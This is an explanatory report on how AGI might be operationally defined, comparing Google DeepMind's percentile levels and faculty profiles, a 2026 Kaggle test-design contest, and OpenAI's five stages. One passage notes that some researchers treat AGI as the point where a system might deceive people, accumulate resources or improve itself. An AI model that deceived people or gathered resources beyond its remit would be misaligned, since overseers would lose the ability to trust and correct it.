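# Operational Definitions of AGI and Whether They Can Settle That a Level Has Been Reached

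## What a definition must fix before it can settle a dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. By contrast, narrow systems such as chess programs and spelling checkers each do one kind of job. OpenAI's mission statement is about AGI, forecasters publish dates for its arrival, and some researchers have held since 2023 that it is already here. They have no agreed test that could show who is right, though several organizations have tried to supply one. The proposals fall into four families: Google DeepMind's levels, which rank systems by percentiles of skilled adults; OpenAI's five stages; economic definitions, which are based on paid work, profit or an expert panel's verdict; and a 2025 set of tests adapted from human intelligence tests.

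### A name before a test

The first known use of the term AGI, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, did not define it by a measurement, as a physicist would define a quantity. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, was about the arms races that new technology might set off. By advanced AGI, Gubrud meant systems, conscious or not, that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace a human brain in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle.

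The phrase caught on only after other people came up with it independently. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind proposal that Legg later co-wrote, puts the episode in 2001. Goertzel liked the phrase well enough but had doubts about "general", because no real system is totally general, and about "intelligence", because nobody has a fully clear idea of what it is.

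A loose definition of AGI does more harm in a contract or a rule than on a book cover. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, a figure mentioned in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that nobody can adjudicate a contractual entitlement or a regulatory trigger that depends on AGI until someone has fixed the category. Morris and colleagues note that some researchers use AGI to mark the point at which a system might deceive people, accumulate resources or improve itself. Safety planners who want to prepare for that point also need a definition that lets them recognise it.

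Forecasts of AGI also depend heavily on the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers then checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. For "full automation of labor", which also requires that the economy put the machines to use, it was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree widely about timelines, even when they share a definition.

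### Decidable definitions

An operational definition specifies which observations or tests decide whether a term applies. The psychologist Edward Tolman needed one for hunger in his experiments with rats and used the time since the last feeding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. For AGI, the event of interest is usually a level crossing, the moment when a system first meets the stated condition for a level. A definition is decidable if people who accept the same evidence must reach the same verdict about the crossing. (Logicians use the word in a stricter sense, about what an algorithm can compute.)

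Most definitions of AGI are not decidable, meaning that people who agree on what a system can do may still disagree on whether it is AGI. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models such as GPT-4 already were AGI, because they could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues considered the same generation of models and disagreed, arguing that a system that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough for its breadth to count. The two sides agreed on what the models could do, so an experiment would not have helped. A decidable definition would have helped, though not with a dispute over the evidence itself, such as whether test questions had leaked into a model's training data.

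A definition must fix five things before anyone can decide whether a system meets it: the tasks, the comparison group, the pass mark, the test conditions and the rule for interpreting the result. Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical preprint, adds that "human-level" comes with no agreed way of combining separate abilities and no fixed resource budget.

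A definition must first specify which tasks a system has to perform. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus once proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements. A system that passes every written test but cannot cook is therefore AGI to one party and not to the other, even when both have the same results.

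Even after the tasks are settled, the choice of comparison group can reverse the verdict. A program might translate Latin better than 99 percent of all adults but worse than half of the adults who read Latin. The phrase "human-level" could refer to either comparison, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools.

The pass mark must include a rule for combining separate scores. This rule matters a great deal when a system has a jagged profile, far above people on some tasks and far below on others. Suppose a system beats 95 percent of the comparison group on six of ten tasks and 5 percent on the other four. Its average percentile is 59. If the threshold is the human median, the system passes if it must exceed the median on average or on more than half of the tasks. It fails if it must do so on nine tasks in ten or on every task. One party can therefore announce a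 pass while another points to the four failures. Morris and colleagues expect the right share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since individual people also fail at some things, and they decline to name a number.

Test conditions cover time, tools, help and the number of attempts. For an AI, many of these depend on the harness, the software that controls the model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on its fortieth attempt with a programming tool, while the people in the comparison had one attempt and a pencil. Whether the model has matched them depends on the conditions the definition sets. The definition must also set the conditions for the people. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be a poor guide to whether it is safe enough,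 because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them.

Last, a definition must fix a rule for turning a score into a verdict. Authors forget this part most easily, because a score seems to need no interpretation. *A Definition of AGI* lets graders use the best tests available at the time, lets different people issue their own AGI scores, and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. This keeps the definition from ageing along with any one test, but it also means that two honest graders can publish different scores. The rule must also cover tests that change over time. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system passes in March and fails a task added in June, one party will say it reached the level in March and the other will deny that it reached the level at all.

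### No sharp line, or several

The survey's 69-year gap and the unsettled pass mark are different kinds of problem. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. The standard example is baldness. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, observes that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but that nothing in how we use the word picks out an exact number of hairs as the boundary between them. An ambiguous term, by contrast, has several boundaries, each of which may be sharp. In the United States, a nineteen-year-old is old enough to vote but too young to buy alcohol. This is not a borderline case of adulthood, because the law sets two exact age limits and the nineteen-year-old falls between them.

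The term "AGI" is both vague and ambiguous. The definition "at least as good as people on most cognitive tasks" is vague because "most" has no exact threshold. The term is also ambiguous because it may or may not require that firms deploy the system, or that the system can cook.

More testing cannot always settle whether a system meets a definition that requires it to pass "most" tasks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most borderline cases are unsettled only relative to a given means of settling them, so a better method of inquiry would give an answer. A model that nobody has yet tested on half of the tasks is one such case. No inquiry can settle an absolute borderline case, such as the maximum height of a short man. Once all the scores are in and a system has passed 55 percent of the tasks, whether 55 percent is "most" in the intended sense is an absolute borderline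 case, and only a decision can settle it.

A vague term can be made precise by choosing a threshold, which people who already agree on the rough area can accept even if it is a little arbitrary. An ambiguous term is harder to settle, because choosing one meaning doesn't answer people who were asking about another. Aguilera Briones writes of three leading definitions, "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." The same preprint uses several families of definition to test one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on ranked levels, tests adapted from human psychology or how efficiently a system learns new skills, and there was too little evidence about labor substitution to judge it under the economic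 definitions. The individual verdicts deserve little weight, because one person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The divergence is more believable, because the families measure different things.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, in which one vague expression corresponds to many more precise ones, so "tall" is ambiguous between many cut-offs. Even on that view, "tall" and "AGI" differ in practice. The candidate cut-offs for "tall" are close together and people rarely mind which one is used, whereas the candidate thresholds for AGI can be reached decades apart.

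Aguilera Briones suspects there is a problem harder to fix than either fault. "Intelligence" may be what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an "essentially contested concept", a term whose correct use competent speakers dispute endlessly because it praises as well as describes. If so, some parties will reject any stipulated threshold, however precise, that applies the term to a system they think does not deserve it. This seems right about how people use the word in public argument. It is less of an obstacle for two firms that sign a contract, because their definition needs to bind only them.

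### Ending the argument about the result

A definition can fix all five parts and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose two managers disagree about whether a job applicant speaks fluent French. They agree to go by a fixed exam with one sitting, no dictionary and a pass mark of 60 out of 100. The applicant scores 64. The result is settled, but the managers may still disagree about whether the applicant is fluent. The applicant may have memorised past papers and be unable to follow a real meeting, while another applicant who grew up speaking French at home may have failed on written grammar.

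The doubt here is about validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can also be more valid but less decidable. An hour's conversation with three native speakers probably measures fluency better than the exam does, but the three may well split two to one. A majority rule would produce a final answer without establishing whether the speaker is fluent.

How much a test's validity matters depends on what the test is used for. If two companies agree that a payment is due when a system passes a certain test, the payment is due even if the test turns out to be a poor guide to intelligence. Someone planning for dangerous systems needs a test that accurately measures what a system can do, because the danger depends on those abilities.

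The Turing test is an example of a test that people dropped for lack of validity. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a person, exchanging text, tries to tell a machine from a human. Morris and colleagues observe that modern language models pass some versions of the game. They conclude that the game is an insufficient criterion, although someone who strictly accepted the test would have had to conclude that the question was answered. They also warn that psychological tests built for people may lack validity for machines, and say researchers should check this before using them.

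### Bridgman's operations

Operationalism comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Existing gauges all broke down at those pressures, so he had to build new ones, and he came to distrust concepts that had no method of measurement. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". People measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, so in Bridgman's view the two methods strictly defined two concepts, which ought to have two names.

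Most philosophers now reject operationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as the core objection that measurement does not exhaust meaning. People mean much more by length, for example, than an agreed standard metre captures. The objection that matters most for AGI is Donald Gillies's point that if a test defines a concept and the concept has no further meaning, there is no point in asking whether the test is valid, because it is valid by convention. If a developer defines AGI as a score of 90 on a given benchmark, any system that scores 90 is AGI by definition, and calling it AGI adds no information beyond the score. Carl Hempel also objected that creating a new concept for every procedure would fragment science into too many concepts of length and temperature. Bridgman himself later admitted that his famous sentence, taken out of context, was "obviously going too far".

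People can catch an invalid test when the concept has meaning beyond the test, as an eighteenth-century case shows. The potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were too hot for a mercury thermometer. He noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures, assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the heat, and based a scale on it. The scale was decidable, because anyone could measure the piece of clay. When he converted it to Fahrenheit, his air-furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected to such figures because every practical chemist had seen silver melt soon after it reached a bright red heat, and Wedgwood's scale put its melting point several times higher than that. Daniell could tell the figures were wrong without a better thermometer because he knew enough about fuel, fire and silver.

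A more modest form of operationalism survives. The philosopher Uljana Feest, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that psychologists who offered operational definitions were "partially and temporarily" specifying how they used a concept, by naming the signs they would take as evidence of it. Tolman did not think that hunger was the number of hours since a rat last ate, but he could control that number in an experiment. A test for AGI can likewise serve as a stand-in for a stated purpose, to be set aside when people know enough about the system to see that the score must be misleading, as with Daniell's silver.

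Bridgman also allowed two procedures to share a name if they gave the same numbers wherever both applied, though he regarded this as a practical convenience, not proof that they measured the same thing. By that rule, two definitions can share the term "AGI" as long as they agree about every system that both can rate. Once they disagree about whether a model qualifies, it is more honest to name the definition used than to use the term alone.

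## Google DeepMind's levels: percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues offer a set of named definitions that people can use instead of just saying "AGI". Their framework, published in 2023 and revised in September 2025, assigns every system a level, and most levels correspond to a percentile of human performance. They based it on the Levels of Driving Automation, an industry standard for self-driving vehicles that, in their view, allowed people to discuss policy and progress in that field clearly.

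### Six principles

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing accounts of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew from them six principles that a definition should satisfy. Three of these limit what a definition should require. It should consider what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system needs neither consciousness nor a human-like way of thinking. It should require cognitive tasks but not physical ones, although a system that can also act in the physical world is more general. It should also go by what a system has shown it can do, even if no one has deployed it. Laws, public opinion or safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use for years, and a definition that required deployment would treat the delay as a lack of ability.

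The framework is also based on the principles that a definition of AGI should require both performance and generality, and that it should mark stages on the way to AGI.

The remaining principle, ecological validity, is that tasks should be ones people do and value outside the laboratory, including those with social or artistic value but no market price. This may mean giving up tests that are easy to score. Morris and colleagues suspect that open-ended and interactive tasks, some of which need a human judge, will be better measures than traditional AI benchmarks or tests adapted from human intelligence tests. They are probably right, but human judges can disagree, which makes it harder to settle whether a system has reached a level.

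### The grid

The framework is a grid. Its rows rate how well a system performs tasks compared with people. Its two columns separate narrow systems, which do one task or a clearly defined set, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. Morris and colleagues chose the examples and call their placement approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
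|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, in their 2023 versions |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
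| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The original version named level 4 "Virtuoso". A general system at level 5 would be what many writers call artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues associate extreme risks mainly with levels 4 and 5. A separate scale describes how much autonomy people give a system.

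A system's overall level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few tasks does not raise it. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual questions. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them Emerging AGI. They suggest that developers include the full mixture of levels in each model's documentation.

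Under the levels, some opposing claims about whether a system is AGI can both be true. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that such models already were AGI becomes the claim that they were Emerging AGI, which Morris and colleagues accept. They think most earlier definitions come closest to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's standard of replacing human labor comes closest to Exceptional AGI. The levels can thus turn an argument over whether a system is AGI into one over whether it is Competent AGI, which is an improvement only if the new question has an answer.

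### How many tasks are "most"

Each level depends on two thresholds, the percentile *q* that a system must reach on a task and the share *k* of tasks on which it must reach that percentile. If *s(q)* is the share of tasks on which a system performs at or above percentile *q*, the system's level is the highest one for which *s(q)* is at least *k*. Morris and colleagues set *q* at 50, 90 and 99 but do not specify *k*.

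Suppose testers have agreed on 100 tasks. A system performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 70 of them, between the 50th and the 89th on 20, and below the 50th on the other 10, though never worse than an unskilled person. It meets the Expert standard on 70 tasks, the Competent standard on 90, including those 70, and the Emerging standard on all 100. Its overall level then depends on what "most" means. If "most" means more than half, the system is Expert AGI. If it means at least 90 percent, the system is Competent AGI. If it means at least 95 percent, the system is only Emerging AGI, the level of ChatGPT in 2023.

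The framework's text partly supports each of them. Morris and colleagues define the levels by performance on "most cognitive tasks". In discussing testing, they write that a system which passes "the majority" of a suitable benchmark can be assumed to have the level for practical purposes, but a few lines later they say that the required share will probably be "a very high percentage". Their one numerical example, a 90 percent rule, is the sort of rule they hesitate to adopt. The system therefore counts as Expert if the threshold is a majority, but not if it is a very high percentage.

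Choosing a value for *k* would not be enough to make the definition decidable, because the share also depends on how testers count tasks. Suppose the 10 tasks at which the example system is weak are all kinds of visual reasoning, and a second team of testers splits each into three. The list now has 120 tasks, the system is weak at 30 of them, and its share at the Competent standard drops from 90 percent to 75. Under the 90 percent rule it loses its Competent rating, although its abilities have not changed. No fact determines whether "writing" is one task or twelve, so a decidable definition needs a fixed list of tasks, perhaps with weights.

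Even a rule with a fixed list of tasks must state what the list represents. Morris and colleagues observe that nobody can enumerate everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do, so any benchmark is a selection. If the 100 tasks were drawn at random from a much larger pool and a system passed 90, the share of the whole pool it could pass might plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent (a standard 95 percent confidence interval). The rule would have to state whether 90 observed passes are enough or whether the testers must be confident about performance on the whole pool. The actual uncertainty is greater because people choose benchmark tasks deliberately, not at random.

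Morris and colleagues also leave open whether a system must always pass certain tasks to qualify, though they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, prerequisites for generality. If learning new skills is required and is among the 10 weak tasks, the system falls short of Competent AGI whatever the value of *k*.

They leave all this open because, they argue, choosing the tasks is a very large job that should involve many organizations and disciplines. They therefore set out to clarify what a benchmark should measure, without proposing one. Their suggestion about documentation also offers a way around the problem. A developer could publish the 70, the 20 and the 10 without naming a level, and a buyer or regulator could apply a threshold suited to the purpose. This would be more useful than a one-word verdict to nearly everyone, but it would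 not be enough for people who need a verdict, such as the parties to a contract that mentions AGI.

### Who counts as skilled

Above the Emerging level, the comparison group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues say that for English writing, this means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This rule prevents a system from reaching a higher level just by outperforming people who have never tried a task, but it doesn't define how much skill a person needs to be included in the comparison group.

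If 1,000 fluent adults each write a short report and a system's report is better than 920 of theirs, the system is at the 92nd percentile, which is Expert performance. But if 100 of those adults are professional writers and 70 of them wrote better reports than the system, it outperforms 30% of professional writers, which is below the Competent level. Both groups have the skill of writing English, so either could count as the "skilled adults."

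Judging by their own example, Morris and colleagues would pick the 1,000. But almost everyone who can draft a merger agreement or read an X-ray is a professional. "Skilled" therefore sets a low bar on everyday tasks and a high one on specialist tasks, which may be what a user of the framework wants. Percentiles are more of a problem for tasks in between. People who can program include students who finished one course last month and engineers with twenty years' experience, so a system's percentile depends heavily on the mix of people in the comparison group.

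The choice of comparison group can change a system's overall level. Suppose that 25 of the 70 strong tasks in the earlier example are like report writing, and the system falls below the median on them when testers compare it only with people who use the skill for a living. If its results on the other tasks stay the same, it now meets the Expert standard on 45 tasks and the Competent standard on 65.

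| Share of tasks required | Level, compared with everyone who has the skill | Level, compared with people who use it for a living |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Expert | Competent |
| At least 90% | Competent | Emerging |
| At least 95% | Emerging | Emerging |

Morris and colleagues apply their own rule loosely. They estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, was an Expert narrow system because its pictures were better than most people could draw. Under their rule, the comparison should be with people who can draw, and a picture that beats most adults' might well not beat those of nine illustrators in ten. This was a quick illustration, and they labelled such placings approximate. Still, if they can slip from skilled adults to adults in general, others will too, and some will have a commercial reason to.

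The top level, Superhuman, requires outperforming every human, but testers only measure a sample. Chess comes close to allowing a full check, since the strongest players are known and a program can play them. No such ranking exists for giving advice or planning a project.

### Tools and ordinary use

A system's percentile also depends on which tools the people it is compared with may use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether those people should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may vary by task. Their principle of ecological validity favors allowing tools wherever people normally work with them. If AI tools are allowed, the human baseline rises as AI improves. A system that beats half of all programmers working alone may not beat half of them a year later, when they all have an AI assistant. If people may use the system being tested, they can submit its answer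 whenever it is better than their own, so no system could easily outperform people who used it well, however good it became.

A system's level also depends on whether it is rated on its best performance or on the results ordinary users get. Morris and colleagues say that DALL-E 2, Expert in theory, may have been only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work, and some bought prompts from specialists. They conclude that a benchmark should approximate performance in deployment. That seems sensible for judging usefulness, but it fits less well with their principle that a definition should be based on potential, which would make the specialists' results the relevant ones.

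### One failure and a growing benchmark

Morris and colleagues point out that it is much easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has. To refute a claim, a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. To establish one, testers need a broad, agreed benchmark with a procedure for adding new tasks, and the system must keep passing as tasks are added. Eventually, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised to matter in practice.

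The asymmetry explains why, when a developer announces high scores on difficult tests, someone posts a simple question that the model gets wrong within hours. A single failure refutes the claim only if the system must pass every task, and Morris and colleagues say that the required share will probably be below 100 percent. Under a 90 percent rule with 100 tasks, a critic needs 11 failures, and an advocate can answer the first ten by saying that nobody is good at everything.

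The two statements are easier to reconcile if an ordinary failure is evidence about many tasks. If a model cannot reliably count the objects in a picture, that is probably also evidence about how well it reads charts, checks inventories and follows assembly diagrams. A failure on an obscure kind of puzzle would not have such wide implications. The critic's example is therefore strong when the same weakness would appear across the benchmark, which can be checked by testing for it there.

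### From tasks to faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), whose contributors included Morris and Legg. It uses psychology to address the missing benchmark. Because a list of tasks could be extended indefinitely, the paper starts from the mental abilities that the tasks draw on, and proposes ten "cognitive faculties".

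Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and holding back habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Each faculty divides into more specific abilities. Memory, for example, includes remembering to do something when a cue arises and discarding outdated information. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that these ten faculties capture what a system needs to be highly general and highly capable. They expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines and some machine abilities to have no human counterpart.

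Their protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty, and the tasks should vary in format and in difficulty for people and stay private so that no model has trained on the answers. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

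Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the 2023 comparison group of skilled adults with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school degree). Such a sample is much easier to recruit than a separate group of skilled people for every task. It also lowers the bar for specialist knowledge, which their taxonomy counts as part of memory. Doctors are well under one percent of adults in most countries, so a system could reach the 99th percentile of the sample on medical knowledge and still know less than any practising doctor.

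### No pass mark for AGI

Burnell and colleagues give no score at which a system becomes AGI. They describe three hypothetical profiles and call none of them AGI. In their account, a system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample and should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they still want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, since no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

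They come closest to a rule when they say what disqualifies a system. They write that a system that lags behind people on one or more faculties clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This drops the 2023 framework's tolerance for a few failures, at least at the level of whole faculties. But they don't put a number on "lags behind" either, so it could mean falling below the median or below the weakest tenth of the sample.

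The second profile also supports a weaker conclusion than they claim. A system just above the median on all ten faculties beats half of people on memory and half on reasoning, but not necessarily the same half. If the ten scores were statistically independent, only about one person in 1,000 (one half multiplied by itself ten times) would score below the system on all ten. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure would be higher, but still well short of half unless the scores were almost perfectly correlated. Likewise, few people are above the median on all ten, so a pass mark set there would exclude most people.

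The third profile is easier to defend. If a system is at the 99th percentile on each of the ten faculties, at most 1 percent of the sample can beat it on any given faculty, so at most 10 percent can beat it on one or more. The system therefore matches or outperforms at least 90 percent of the sample on all ten, which is a fair reading of "almost anyone".

Testers first need one score per faculty, and Burnell and colleagues leave the method open. The simplest is to combine the results from all of a faculty's tasks. They also suggest item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions a test-taker answers correctly, allowing for how hard each question is. The two methods can give different scores to a system with a jagged profile, because the usual item-response models assume that a test-taker who solves hard questions will mostly solve easy ones. These models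 fit a system badly if it solves hard questions but fails easy ones.

They also want testers to report uncertainty, which comes from poor tasks, tests that fail to isolate the intended faculty, and randomness in the system's answers. A system whose reasoning score is at the 52nd percentile, plus or minus five points, could be above or below the median.

Burnell and colleagues take a firmer position on tools than the 2023 framework did. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and because people will use the system as a whole. They admit the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. They say the people in the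 human baseline should at least get the same tools, and that testers must decide the rest for each test.

Burnell and colleagues also say there are good theoretical reasons to think that each of the ten faculties matters for real work, but that the experiments to test this still have to be done. They do not offer the profile as a substitute for testing a system on the job it is meant to do.

### The contest for missing tests

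Existing benchmarks cannot fill in such a profile. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the better tests are public, so models may have trained on them. Google therefore turned to Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest, open from March 17 to April 16, to design tests for those four faculties or for executive functions. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

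One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by two researchers at the research arm of Eros Innovation, a media and AI group serving the Indian market. According to the company's press release, *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), GAUGE checks whether a model that expresses uncertainty then acts on it, for instance by declining to answer. The researchers ran it on eight models from four families, with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The press release gives no results for people.

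Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize for executive functions. In one kind of game, a player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by zxsimon, one of the two designers, describes a small Claude model that spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. The model wrote that this had been a critical mistake but kept building. The other kind is a simplified monster battle in which the player must discover which creature beats which. All five people who tried the battle games found them quite trivial.

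Five people are enough to suggest that a game is easy for humans, but far too few to show where a model falls among human adults, which the profile requires. zxsimon also acknowledges that Turn Bench neither closely resembles the work it is supposed to predict nor gives stable results when the prompts change, and argues that a good test should do at least one of these. zxsimon also worries that the models may not have performed at their best, since any score reflects both ability and how well the prompt draws it out.

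Choosing the winners also took judgment. Two Kaggle employees, Kang and Aaron (2026), said in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, a talk given while the contest was running, that judging innovation and creativity still requires human experts and that getting those experts to agree takes work. According to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, a site about no-code software, commenters on the forum Hacker News thought AI had written another grand-prize entry. The piece doesn't include the entry's name or any evidence beyond the forum thread, so the charge is hard to assess.

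The contest produced separate tests for five faculties, but a profile needs tests of ten and a large human sample that has taken all of them. The protocol also requires private questions, which may conflict with the contest's openness. Kang and Aaron describe open-source results as part of what Kaggle wants from such contests. Games like Turn Bench may avoid this problem by generating new scenarios, which a published list of questions cannot do.

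Kang and Aaron also give an example of how much the set-up can affect a score. Kaggle and one AI lab published a benchmark, and a rival lab objected to its own model's results, reran the test and got substantially better ones. The rival had switched on compaction, a feature that condenses earlier material so that a model can keep working on a long task, while Kaggle had left it off for every model. Both sets of scores were accurate for the set-ups used, and a definition that named only the benchmark would not specify which to use.

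In November 2026 Google DeepMind also began to collect failures. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduced 544 prompts that test reliability. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes them as simple, everyday questions that a model has to answer correctly every time. A further $50,000 in prizes was available for tasks that leading models still get wrong.

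Requiring a model to be right every time is much harsher than it sounds. If a model answers each question correctly 99 times in 100 and attempts each of 544 questions ten times, it would get about 52 of them wrong at least once. People make slips too, especially on the tenth repetition of a dull question, so testers need to know how often people make the same mistakes under the same repetition before counting such failures against a claim to a human percentile.

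## OpenAI's five stages

Morris and colleagues attached a percentile to most of their levels and named a group of people to compare a system with. OpenAI's scale, which became public eight months later, has no percentiles and has a comparison group for only one stage. Its stages describe what an AI does: hold a conversation, solve problems, take actions, help with invention, and run an organization. OpenAI calls them levels, but this report calls them stages to distinguish them from Google DeepMind's levels.

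### What OpenAI said and what the press added

OpenAI presented the scale to its employees on July 9, 2024, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. Bloomberg made it public two days later in *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg about the meeting and said executives placed the company on the first stage and close to the second. Senior leaders had drawn up the scale, considered it a work in progress and might change it after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

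Bloomberg reproduced the short wording of each stage from an OpenAI document, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeated it. Bloomberg also described the stages more fully in its own words.

| Stage | OpenAI's short wording | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Converses with people, like the AI available in 2024 |
| 2, Reasoners | Human-level problem solving | Does basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
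| 3, Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4, Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5, Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The wording changed again when other outlets reported the scale. In The Decoder's version, Innovators can make new inventions, while in OpenAI's document they need only aid in invention. *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI*, in Tom's Guide, describes the last stage as AI that does all of an organization's work independently. Tom's Guide also cautioned that OpenAI had not confirmed the stages were genuine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed them in October 2024 by listing the five names on stage, though he added the word "roughly".

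### Kinds of activity, not amounts of ability

A system either exceeds a percentile or falls short of it, but OpenAI's stages describe kinds of activity, such as taking actions, which a system can do well, badly or only once. A system can therefore reach a late stage weakly while failing an earlier one. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, aids in invention by helping scientists who design drugs, but it cannot hold a conversation. By OpenAI's wording, it qualifies as an Innovator, the fourth stage, but not as a Chatbot, the first.

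Neither OpenAI's wording nor Bloomberg's requires a system to pass through all the stages in order. A defender could sensibly add that requirement, but the order is doubtful. Many people run errands for days without being able to solve doctorate-level problems, and a cleaning firm can do well without employing anyone who can solve them. An AI that ran such a firm would reach the last stage without passing the second.

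Even if everyone accepted the order of the stages, they would still need to know when a system had passed each one, and OpenAI's stages lack most of the five parts of a decidable definition.

The conversation stage has no pass mark. Even ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned users' statements back into questions, conversed with people in a limited way.

Of the five stages, Reasoners comes closest to a usable definition, because Bloomberg's description specifies a comparison group, people with doctorates, and one test condition, that they have no tools. It doesn't specify whether a chemist would compete with the system on chemistry or on history, or whether the system may use tools. The word "basic" is also odd, since a doctorate gives little advantage on basic problems. OpenAI's own wording includes none of these details, only "human-level", which Axios thought could be as hard to specify as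 AGI itself.

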